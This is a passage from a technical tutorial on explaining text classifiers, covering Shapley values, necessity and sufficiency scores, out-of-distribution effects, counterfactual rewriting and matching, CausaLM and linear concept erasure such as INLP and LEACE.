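where π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original. Practical versions usually add a constant to the formula. With all four combinations of the two insults equally weighted and a constant included, each insult gets a score of 0.5. Pham and colleagues used 1,000 versions per text, with about half the words missing on average.

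Shapley values weight the combinations by a fixed rule. For n words, the score of word i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With two insults, each comes first in half the orders and raises the output by 1, and comes second in the other half and adds nothing. Each therefore gets 0.5, and the scores add up to the full change in output.

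Calculating Shapley values exactly requires covering every subset of the words. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets, and one of 299 words has about 10⁹⁰. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples subsets and fits a linear formula as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the result approaches the Shapley values. The computation required remains an obstacle for large models. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models' predictions on financial text, lists this as a notable limitation.

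Averaging over subsets of words still requires choosing what replaces an absent word. With neutral replacements of equal strength, the toy classifier's Shapley values are +3.0 for "superb", −1.0 for "dull" and zero for the other two tokens. With deletion, and the logit of an empty text set to 0, they are +7.81 for "superb", −3.69 for "dull", −0.45 for "but" and −1.67 for the full stop. Both sets add up to 2.0. The deletion scores are larger in magnitude because the average includes very short texts, such as "superb" alone, which has a logit of 15. Averages over subsets can therefore depend more heavily on the removal method than leave-one-out scores do.

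### Necessity and sufficiency

Shapley values also do not show whether either of two words is enough or both are required. In the insult classifier, either word is enough, and each gets 0.5. Each word also gets 0.5 in a classifier that flags a comment only if it contains both an expression of hatred and the name of a group, so that f = x₁ × x₂.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, keep these apart by giving each word two scores. Let a be the word at position i of a text that the classifier labels y, let a′ be an alternative word, and let y′ be the other label. For texts c that resemble the original,

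necessity = P(f(c with a′ at i) = y′ | c has a at i, f(c) = y)

sufficiency = P(f(c with a at i) = y | c has a′ at i, f(c) = y′).

A word's necessity for a label y is the probability that replacing the word changes the label. Its sufficiency is the probability that inserting it into a similar text with the other label produces y.

In the sentence "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat "women" as highly necessary to the hate speech label, because replacing it can give "I hate oranges", which is not hate speech. The word should have low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

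To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues blank out random subsets of the words, have a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens, and run the classifier on the results. They estimate the necessity of "women" from versions in which "women" was among the blanked words, such as "I hate surprises." They estimate its sufficiency from versions that keep "women" and change other words, comparing the average prediction with a baseline. They generate about 100 versions per word for each score. To save computation, they do not check the conditions on f(c) in the definitions, so the results are approximations.

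The necessity estimate weights a version with k replaced words in proportion to 1/k, because any of the k changes could have flipped the label. Suppose the label flips for "I hate ___" and "I ___ ___" but not for "___ hate ___". The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the necessity of "women" is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The sufficiency estimate gives a version of an n-word text a weight of 1/(n − k), because the credit is divided among the n − k original words that remain. A version that keeps only "women" has weight 1, and one that keeps "hate women" has weight 1/2.

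Applying these weights to the two small classifiers separates them, if the infills are harmless and each subset occurs equally often:

| Score of each word | Either word is enough | Both words are required |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Necessity | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 |

A language model trained on ordinary social media posts might well complete "___ women" with something hateful. A good classifier would then flag the result because of the infill, but the method would attribute the prediction to "women". To prevent a word from affecting the prediction through the infill, Balkır and colleagues trained their infilling model only on about 130,000 posts and comments labelled as neutral. This restricts the method to tasks with a neutral class, and they explain only predictions of the other class. A film review classifier that chooses between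 positive and negative, for example, has no obvious source of neutral text.

They tested the scores on HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers. They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, each labelled in two ways, for hate speech alone or for abuse in general. They computed the scores of "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful sentences and compared them with each classifier's errors on other sentences. The false alarms in the table are sentences that the classifier flagged although they were neutral or friendly towards the group.

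| Classifier | Sufficiency, women | False alarms, women | Sufficiency, Muslims | False alarms, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Across these twelve pairs, the correlation with false alarms is 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.76 for scores from SHAP, the Shapley value software. The difference is clearest for the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers. Their SHAP scores for "Muslims" are almost equal, at 0.39 and 0.37, but one classifier raises false alarms on 78% of the harmless sentences and the other on 22%. Their sufficiency scores are 0.82 and 0.41. LIME gave "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier, which also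 raises false alarms on 78%.

Necessity scores are informative about a different error, flagging abuse aimed at objects. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both groups, 0.54 and 0.65, and flagged 37% of sentences that abused objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest, 0.96 and 0.97, and flagged none of them. These sentences weren't used to compute the scores, so this is better evidence for the scores than agreement with human intuition, though it covers only two groups and one task.

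The scores depend on what replaces the removed words. When Balkır and colleagues used mask tokens instead of infills, sufficiency changed by at most 0.01, but the necessity of "women" in the Founta abuse classifier fell from 0.54 to 0.19. The general pattern across classifiers stayed the same. Mask tokens are therefore reasonable for quick comparisons of classifiers, but a necessity score of 0.54 is hard to interpret without a description of the replacements.

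### The objection from strange inputs

All these procedures run the classifier on artificial texts, many of which are unlike anything in its training data. The **out-of-distribution objection** is that a changed output may therefore reflect how unusual the text is rather than the loss of the word.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed the scale of the problem on images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed, so most of the drop must have come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

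Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the worry but reject this way of stating it. They argue that, for a fixed network, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output. A network trained on inputs like the damaged one would be a different network. Their own objection is that people expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends largely on accidents such as the random initial weights.

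They imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Every score therefore compares the output for a word with an output that the training data did not shape. The intervention has a real effect, but measuring that effect does not answer people's original question well. This seems the better version of the objection, and it explains why a correctly measured causal effect can still mislead.

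The danger grows with the number of words removed. Pham and colleagues found that the texts LIME creates by removing half the words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, far more than single deletions did. Some of that drop is legitimate, since the missing words carried information. But methods that average over subsets of words rely on inputs like these.

### What the remedies cost

One way to make the altered text more natural is to replace the removed words with plausible ones. Pham and colleagues found that using BERT to fill in the words LIME removes gave slightly but consistently better results when they deleted the top-scoring words and retrained the classifier, but it did not bring the scores closer to human judgements.

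*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and needs only 20 rewritten versions per text. The model keeps the chosen words unchanged and fills the gaps to preserve the label in half the versions and to change it in the other half. On film reviews, the scores matched human highlights 34% better than LIME's by the paper's main measure. This is evidence that the scores are plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the classifier. The procedure also tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so the scores may partly reflect prior beliefs about which words should matter.

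Fluent infills can also add new evidence. In Kim and colleagues' example, one candidate to replace the comma was "not", which lowered the probability of "positive" to 0.457. Hase and colleagues removed 20% to 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Replacing tokens with mask tokens or ignoring them reduced accuracy the least. Averaging over infills was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words changed the meaning.

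The other solution is to train the classifier on altered texts so that they become familiar inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the same label but most of its tokens removed. Accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 0.7 points on average. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also trains on masked texts, then uses a statistical test to check that they are familiar inputs for the classifier.

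Such training produces a new classifier, and the explanation applies only to that one. This is fine for a team that will use the new classifier, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision an older system has already made, or a system they can access only through a provider's interface.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes less computation than retraining. They leave the network unchanged and fit a small linear adjustment to its logits. On medical images, tables and exam questions, with Llama-3.1-8B answering the questions, this often worked as well as retraining or better. But they fit the adjustment so that an altered input gets the same label as the original, even if the alteration removed the decisive words. The adjustment could therefore hide some real effects along with the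 distortion. The method also requires access to the logits.

### How to detect the problem

An investigator can test whether removing words distorts predictions in general before computing any scores. Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the classifier chooses each label on intact texts and on texts with randomly removed words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. If "positive" rises from 50% to 80% of predictions, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. The test requires only the predicted labels, so it also works on closed systems. A shift is not always a fault. For example, a hate speech classifier should choose "not hateful" more often when words are missing, because some of the missing words will be the hateful ones.

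If the classifier is a language model whose probabilities are accessible, the investigator can measure how improbable each altered text is under the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) took 200 film review sentences and set a threshold of improbability that only 1% of the originals exceeded. It then replaced 10% to 50% of the words, choosing those that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how many altered texts exceeded the threshold. It tested three attribution methods on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, one fine-tuned for the task and one that only followed a prompt.

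| Replacement | Strange to the fine-tuned model | Strange to the prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Ignored by attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Infill by a language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–11% |

For a prompted model, mask tokens are a poor choice and infilling is much safer. Basu and Chakraborty also avoid masking in such models because it produces degenerate outputs. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign of resilience, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to recognise odd text. The model may therefore have become worse at detecting odd text while still being affected by it.

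The most direct check is to repeat the explanation with a different way of removing words. Basu and Chakraborty both delete words and replace them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding replacements that indicate a label. If a word ranks highly under both methods, its rank is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them. If it ranks highly under only one, as the full stop does in the toy classifier, the investigator should find out what else that intervention changed. With infills, reading some of the altered texts can be enough.

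## Rewriting a text so that one concept changes

Researchers use the term "counterfactual explanation" for both the smallest edit that changes a classifier's label and the counterfactual text, which is the text that would have existed had one concept been different, whatever label the classifier gives it. For example, to find the smallest edit to the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," a researcher chooses a different rating and then searches for wording that produces it. To measure the effect of service, the researcher instead makes the waiter friendly and records the resulting rating.

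### The smallest edit that flips the label

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed label-flipping explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns what to contest or change without needing to understand the program. There are usually several ways to reach the other outcome, and a single explanation may name something the applicant cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several. The method changes the program's inputs directly, so it requires no causal graph, but it ignores whatever else would be different about a person who earned 50% more.

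A text has too many possible edits to try them all. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, narrowed the search with a second network, an editor that fills gaps in a text. To train it, they computed the gradient of the label's logit with respect to each token's embedding and hid the tokens with the largest gradients, between 20% and 55% of each text. The editor received the label followed by the remaining text and learned to restore the hidden tokens, which taught it which wording goes with which label.

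To explain a prediction, MiCE puts the other label in front of the text and works in rounds:

1. It hides a share of the tokens, again starting with those that have the largest gradients.
2. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways, and the classifier labels each result.
3. A binary search repeats this for four different shares, to find one just large enough to flip the label.
4. If nothing has flipped, the three most promising texts go into another round, up to a maximum of three rounds.

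The first round takes 4 × 15 = 60 runs of the classifier and each later round takes 180, so a text can need 420 runs over three rounds. Ross and colleagues needed about 15 seconds on average for a film review of 230 tokens. They flipped the label of all 5,000 reviews they tried, with edits that amounted to 17% to 19% of the words.

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences to write variations of any sentence it is given. A user can ask for one of eight kinds of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and can mark where it should happen. The classifier plays no part in writing the variations, so, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, they explain a particular classifier only once somebody selects the ones that change its prediction most.

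Selecting only edits that flip the prediction can hide faults. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "It is great for kids." and a classifier that still returns "positive" for "It is scary for kids." and "It is great for no one." A search for flips would discard both edits, although they show that the classifier handles the sentence incorrectly.

### What a flipped label establishes

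A flip proves that the classifier gives the edited text the other label, and this can be a useful clue to what the classifier relies on. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, a warm film review became "negative" when its closing score changed from 7/10 to 4/10. This edit led them to suspect that the classifier relied on such scores, so they looked at 902 reviews that had flipped after changes to at most 5% of the text. They ranked words by how much more often the edits involved them than their frequency would predict. The top three words removed to make a review negative were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", which supported their suspicion.

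A flipped label does not show that the replaced word was the only cause of the original label, or even the main one. The toy classifier gives "Dull but superb." a logit of 2.0. Suppose "decent" has the same strength as "superb" but a value of 0.5. Replacing "superb" with "decent" gives a logit of 5 × (−0.2 + 0.1) = −0.5. Suppose also that "unbearable" has the same strength as "dull" and a value of −4. Replacing "dull" with "unbearable" gives 5 × (−0.8 + 0.6) = −1.0. Both edits flip the label, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that the review was labeled positive because of "dull", which counted against that label.

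Real texts also have several edits that flip a classifier's prediction. For 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits that flipped the same classifier's prediction. On average, MiCE also changed only 30% of the words that people had changed.

The size of an edit also does not measure the effect of a concept. It depends mostly on how close the original text was to the decision boundary. One mild substitution may flip the label of a text with a logit of 0.2, while a text with a logit of 6 may need a complete rewrite, even if every word has the same effect in both. The search also favours edits that flip the label through some quirk of wording. If each of 420 candidates had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the search would find at least one in 98.5% of texts. The change in probability that the selected edit produces is therefore not a fair estimate of what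 that kind of edit usually does.

Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction. An investigator can check this by undoing some of the changes and rerunning the classifier. An edit with five separate changes has 30 smaller versions to try.

### Asking a language model for the other text

To estimate how the service described in a restaurant review affects a classifier's output, the investigator has to specify the change in service without requiring a particular output. People can rewrite texts this way, but slowly; Wu and colleagues cite four to five minutes per text. Abraham and colleagues had crowd workers expand 2,299 restaurant reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts. In 2023, Gat and colleagues used ChatGPT for the rewriting instead.

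The instructions for the language model come from the causal graph. In the graph for restaurant reviews, the circumstances of the visit affect the food, service, ambiance and noise, and these four concepts affect both the text and the diner's star rating. Food, ambiance and noise can therefore vary together with service even though service does not cause them. These three concepts form the **adjustment set**, which the language model must hold fixed when it changes the service in a review.

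The diner's star rating must be allowed to change, because service affects it. If the language model had to make the waiter friendly but keep the review at four stars, it would need to invent a new fault, perhaps an overcooked lobster. The classifier's output would then barely change, and service would seem not to matter.

For the lobster review, the instruction is to change the service from bad to good, keep what the review says about the food and decor, and add nothing about noise, which the diner did not mention. Gat and colleagues also tried a longer prompt with three examples of human rewrites for the concept being changed.

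The prompt is harder to write when the concept being changed affects other concepts. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on synthetic CVs, where gender affects education and work experience. The first specified only the change. The second also told the language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, to keep every other concept fixed, while the third told it to keep only the confounders fixed. The fourth added a list of the mediators to the third and left Gemini to determine how they should change in response. Toker and colleagues call the fourth prompt the best-performing and use it in their other experiments, but keeping everything else fixed scored slightly better in their reported results. A possible reason is that Gemini's changes to the mediators were worse than leaving them unchanged.

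The investigator then asks for several versions and checks each one with **concept predictors**, which are small classifiers trained on labelled reviews to recognise whether a text praises, criticises or ignores the food, the service and so on. Suppose the classifier under study predicts a star rating, and the language model returns five versions:

| Text | Food | Ambiance | Service | Predicted stars |
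|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | good | good | bad | 3.9 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | good | good | good | 4.8 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and attentive waiter. | good | good | good | 4.7 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and the waiter was kind. | good | good | good | 4.6 |
| Excellent lobster and decor, but slightly brusque waiter. | good | good | bad | 4.1 |
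| Excellent decor and friendly waiter. | not mentioned | good | good | 4.5 |

The version with the brusque waiter fails because the service is still bad, and the last version fails because the lobster has disappeared. With K versions left, the estimate is

ICaCE ≈ (1/K) × Σ f(x′ₖ) − f(x),

where x′ₖ is the k-th version. The three good versions average 4.7, so the estimated effect is +0.8 stars. All five together would have given +0.64.

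Gat and colleagues used this kind of filter when they prepared training data for the matching method described below. They also removed empty answers and replies in which ChatGPT mentioned being a language model. The filter can itself introduce bias. If the concept predictors detect only blunt praise, the remaining versions will all be blunt, and the estimate will measure only the effect of blunt praise.

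Averaging over versions reduces the influence of accidental wording. If the versions' errors are independent and average to zero, averaging ten versions reduces the typical error by a factor of about three. It does not reduce an error that all the versions share.

Gat and colleagues prove a theorem that relies on the same assumption. They call an explanation method **order-faithful** if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true average effect. A method that uses approximate counterfactual texts is order-faithful in expectation. A method that uses only the observed texts, the classifier's outputs and the labels of the concept in question can fail to be. The proof adds a hidden common cause that leaves all these data unchanged but reverses the true order of two effects. The method must give the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Because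 the theorem defines an approximate counterfactual as one whose errors average zero, it shows why good counterfactual texts are useful but not whether a language model writes them.

### Borrowing a real text instead

**Matching** uses a real text instead of a generated one. The investigator collects reviews that praise the service and picks the one most like the lobster review in other respects. Gat and colleagues' example of a match is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The estimated effect is the classifier's output for this review minus its output for the original. As with generated versions, averaging over several matches makes the estimate steadier.

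The difficulty is to define resemblance. A simple approach is to have a language model turn each text x into a list of numbers φ(x), usually by averaging its tokens' final activations, and to compare the lists by their cosine similarity:

s(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) / (|φ(x)| |φ(x′)|).

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. General-purpose lists of this kind reflect topic and wording as well as opinion. The review "Awful lobster and decor, but friendly waiter." shares most of its words with the original, so it could easily rank above the pizza review. The investigator would then attribute the effect of bad food to the waiter's behavior.

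φ can also come from a network fine-tuned to predict the label, so that the numbers reflect whatever matters for the task. This carries the same risk as telling a language model to keep the star rating fixed. Such a network places four-star reviews near each other, so the closest match with a friendly waiter may well have some other fault. This kind of matching did poorly on Gat and colleagues' restaurant reviews but best of all on Toker and colleagues' synthetic documents.

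A **propensity score**, a standard tool in medical statistics, is the probability that a case receives the treatment, given its confounders. Researchers compare treated and untreated cases with similar scores. Gat and colleagues tried a version that uses a concept predictor to estimate, from the whole review, the probability that the service was good. But the original review says outright that the waiter was rude, so it might score 0.01 while nearly every candidate scores 0.99. The closest candidate would then be the one that is vaguest about the service, whatever it says about the food. This probably explains why the method did no better than choosing a match at random. A score based only on food, ambiance and noise would avoid the problem.

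Abraham and colleagues' method, Approx, matches reviews on predicted concept values. It uses concept predictors to label every review, then randomly picks one with good service and the same labels for the other three concepts. Approx needs no measure of similarity, but there may be no matching review. In that case, Toker and colleagues allow one mismatch. They also propose a version called ConVecs, which joins each review's predicted probabilities for all the concepts into one list and compares the lists by cosine similarity, so that reviews that don't match exactly can still be ranked.

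### Training a measure of similarity

Gat and colleagues trained a network to produce lists of numbers in which a text lies close to its own counterfactuals. For each training text and each change of concept, they assembled four sets of examples. For the lobster review and a change to good service, the sets could contain:

| Set | Example | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | ChatGPT changes the service |
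| Matches | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | A real review with the right concept values |
| Wrong counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. | ChatGPT changes another concept, here the decor |
| Wrong matches | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. | A real review with other concept values |

The training aims to rank the sets by similarity in the order of the table. Wrong counterfactuals rank above wrong matches because they at least preserve the writer's style. For each pair of sets, the higher one supplies the positive examples x₊ and the lower one the negative examples x₋, and the network minimises the **contrastive loss**

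−log [ Σ exp(s(x, x₊)/τ) / (Σ exp(s(x, x₊)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x₋)/τ)) ],

with τ = 0.1. Suppose there is one example of each kind. If the positive example has a similarity of 0.8 and the negative one 0.7, the loss is 0.31. If the negative example rises to 0.9, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two apart. The four sets form six pairs, which gives six such terms.

Wrong counterfactuals are useful in training because they closely resemble the original. When Gat and colleagues left them out, or did not filter ChatGPT's output, the network ranked wrong counterfactuals above genuine matches. This happened only when they had added such texts to the candidates. When all the candidates were real reviews, leaving out any one of the training sets hardly mattered, so an investigator with an ordinary collection of texts may not need the full procedure.

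### What each method costs

Gat and colleagues timed the methods on texts of 50 tokens, with one counterfactual or match per text:

| Method | One text | 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instruction only | 2.45 s | 245 s |
| T5, a small model fine-tuned on human rewrites | 0.84 s | 84 s |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.86 s | 1.95 s |
| Matching with the trained network | 0.03 s | 0.27 s |

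They report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating text, a figure based on ChatGPT and a batch of 100 texts. For a single text, matching is about 80 times faster than ChatGPT and 28 times faster than T5. The generators' times for 100 texts are 100 times those for one, so sending many requests at once would narrow the gap. Generating extra versions of a text adds little time, as ChatGPT took 2.95 seconds to produce ten.

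The table does not include the preparation for each method. Matching needs a collection of texts with known values for the concept, and the trained network also needs ChatGPT's rewrites and separate training for each concept. Neither the rewrites nor the matches depend on the classifier, so the same pairs can be used to compare many classifiers. Generation is simpler for a handful of disputed decisions. Matching makes more sense for large volumes, or when privacy rules prevent an organisation from sending texts to an outside provider.

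### Recognising a bad counterfactual

If an edit changes other concepts, the concept predictors or human readers will label those concepts differently in the original and edited texts. The investigator should remove such edited versions and report how many were rejected. A high rejection rate for one concept suggests that the language model cannot change it without changing others, and the few remaining versions may be unusual.

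Edits that are too slight leave the target concept's label unchanged. This is most dangerous for sensitive concepts, because a small effect is welcome and people are less likely to question it. Toker and colleagues asked people to check whether documents written by GPT-4o expressed the intended concept values. The readers could find or infer all the values in patients' descriptions of symptoms and 97.9% in interviews with nurses, but only 84.7% in CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that the model tends not to express socially sensitive concepts fully. If 15.3% of rewritten CVs failed to express a change of race, and so had no effect on the classifier, a true average effect of 0.50 would appear as 0.42, making the classifier look fairer than it is.

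Poor overlap affects matching most. It shows up as an empty set of matches, a best match with low similarity, or an estimate that drifts as the investigator adds more matches. Restaurant reviews have four concepts with three values each, giving 81 combinations. Gat and colleagues had about 730 candidates, an average of nine per combination, but some combinations are much rarer. The nurse interviews have seven concepts and 3,456 combinations, and Toker and colleagues set aside only about 500 texts for building explanations, so most interviews may have no exact match.

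The hardest failure to detect is a text that a competent human editor would have written but the world would not have produced. One of Toker and colleagues' synthetic interviews is with James, an African American nurse on a psychiatric ward. In their structural causal model, the department is a number from 0 to 3, where 1 stands for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. For an African American nurse it is

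department = round(0.5 × male + 0.4 + noise),

where "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. If James's noise term is 0.7, the equation gives 1.6 for a man, which rounds to psychiatry, and 1.1 for a woman, which rounds to intensive care. The counterfactual interview is accordingly with a woman who works in intensive care. An editor told to change the nurse's gender would probably change the name and the answer about gender, and leave the ward alone.

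The interviews are meant for classifiers that predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work. In the equation for that outcome, being male adds 0.5 to the score before rounding, and so does each increase of one in the department number. A classifier that had learned this equation would lower its score by 1.0 for the true counterfactual but by only 0.5 for the editor's version.

The editor's version reads well and would pass a filter that requires all other concepts to stay the same. It would also agree with counterfactual texts written by people, because people edit in the same way. Toker and colleagues give this as the reason language models' rewrites beat matching when judged against human edits but lost to it on synthetic documents with a known causal model. Gemini-1.5-Pro dates from 2024, and newer models may follow instructions more reliably, but better writing would not solve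 this problem, because a language model that has no data from a hospital cannot determine how the hospital assigns its nurses.

An investigator who does have such data can compare how often a mediator changes in the rewritten texts with how often it should. Gat and colleagues suggest reweighting the texts to correct a mismatch. Suppose half of all patients with a mild cough have a sore throat, but only 20% of the rewritten messages mention one. Messages that mention it get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.6 when the message mentions a sore throat and 0.3 when it does not, reweighting raises the average probability from 0.36 to 0.45. The correction requires the probability of a sore throat after an intervention on the cough, which the investigator must estimate from patients' records under the same assumptions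 about confounding as before.

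## Erasing or changing a concept in the model's internal representation

Some concepts are spread so widely through a text that nobody can edit them out. To remove the main topic of a book review, for example, an editor would have to write a different review. An investigator with access to the network can instead change the activations that represent the text. This method requires texts labelled for the concept, but no counterfactual texts. The drawback is that people can't spot mistakes by reading a list of 768 altered numbers, as they can by reading a rewritten review.

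### Training a copy of the model to forget

CausaLM, which Feder and colleagues built on BERT, changes the network after its general training and before its training on the task:

1. The investigator draws a causal graph and chooses a treated concept, whose effect they want to measure, and control concepts that may be confounded with it.
2. They continue training a second copy of BERT on its original tasks, which are to predict hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. They also attach small classifiers that predict the treated and control concepts from the copy's activations.
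3. They train one task classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and run both on the same test texts.

In the second step, the copy's parameters change so as to minimise

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ L_treated,

where each L is the error on one task and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The small classifier for the treated concept learns to predict it as well as possible, while the minus sign pushes BERT's own parameters towards activations that make this prediction fail. When the treated concept is adjectives, this classifier has to tell whether a hidden word is an adjective, and the control task is to name the part of speech of every other word.

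The effect measure is the textual representation-based average treatment effect (TReATE). For N test texts, its estimate is

TReATE = (1/N) Σ |f(φ(xᵢ)) − f′(φ′(xᵢ))|,

where φ and φ′ are the original and altered representations, f and f′ are the classifiers trained on them, and the bars add up the absolute changes in probability over all the labels. Unlike the formal definition discussed earlier, this estimate takes absolute values text by text, so opposite effects do not cancel. Accidental differences between the two trained models do not cancel either, so the estimate will usually be above zero even for a concept with no effect.

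### Estimated and true effects

Feder and colleagues tested CausaLM on concepts for which they could make counterfactual texts automatically. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from reviews that a classifier labels positive or negative. For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", for a classifier that predicts the person's mood. To make each counterfactual sentence, they changed the name and, for gender, the pronouns. Each dataset has three versions with increasing correlation between the concept and the label (0.001, 0.074 and 0.245 for gender).

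| Concept | Version | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
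| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates are all within 0.04 of the true effects. That is a small error for adjectives, but the estimate for race in the balanced version is more than three times the true value. A simple comparison of average outputs with and without the concept did much worse for adjectives, with an estimate of 0.01 in the balanced version. But that comparison averages before taking absolute values, so it would miss effects that raise some probabilities and lower others.

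Topics have no known true effect against which to check the estimates. Feder and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary of the reviews into 50 topics, and chose the one most typical of film reviews. In the balanced version, its estimated effect was 0.207 on film reviews, 0.185 on reviews of books and of DVDs, 0.147 on kitchen appliances and 0.140 on electronics. They take this order as a sign that the method works. The size of the lower estimates is less reassuring, because the estimate falls by only a third from film to electronics reviews, while the topic's average share of a review falls from 28% to 0.3%. Unless the absence of film talk affects the classifier, much of the estimate probably comes from comparing two differently trained models.

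Adding a second control to the topic experiments barely changed the estimates, as described earlier, but the main results do not include CausaLM without any control concept. The nearest comparison is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in the last column of the table, which has no control concepts and overestimates every effect. Feder and colleagues suggest the missing controls may be why. But INLP also edits the representation differently, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much the controls contribute.

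### Erasing a concept with linear algebra

Linear methods keep BERT's parameters fixed and apply a formula to its activations. A linear probe predicts a concept from a list of activations h by computing w·h + b, where w and b are numbers set in training. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w,

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

makes w·h′ zero for every text, so this probe no longer works. A new probe can often find the concept along another direction. INLP therefore trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats this until probes do hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the result as

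h′ = (I − (R₀ + … + Rₙ)) h,

where I leaves h unchanged and each R picks out the part of h along the directions found in one round. With many labels, each round removes many directions. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation to erase the grammatical relations between words, which have 41 labels.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this search is unnecessary. No linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. The "if" part follows because a linear classifier's average output for a group of texts with the same concept value equals its output on the group's average representation. When those averages are equal, the classifier's average output is the same for every group, and under the usual measures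 of error, variation around that average can only increase the error. Equal averages also mean that every activation has zero covariance with the concept.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest linear edit that achieves this, measured by the mean squared change in the activations. For a concept with two values it is

h′ = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

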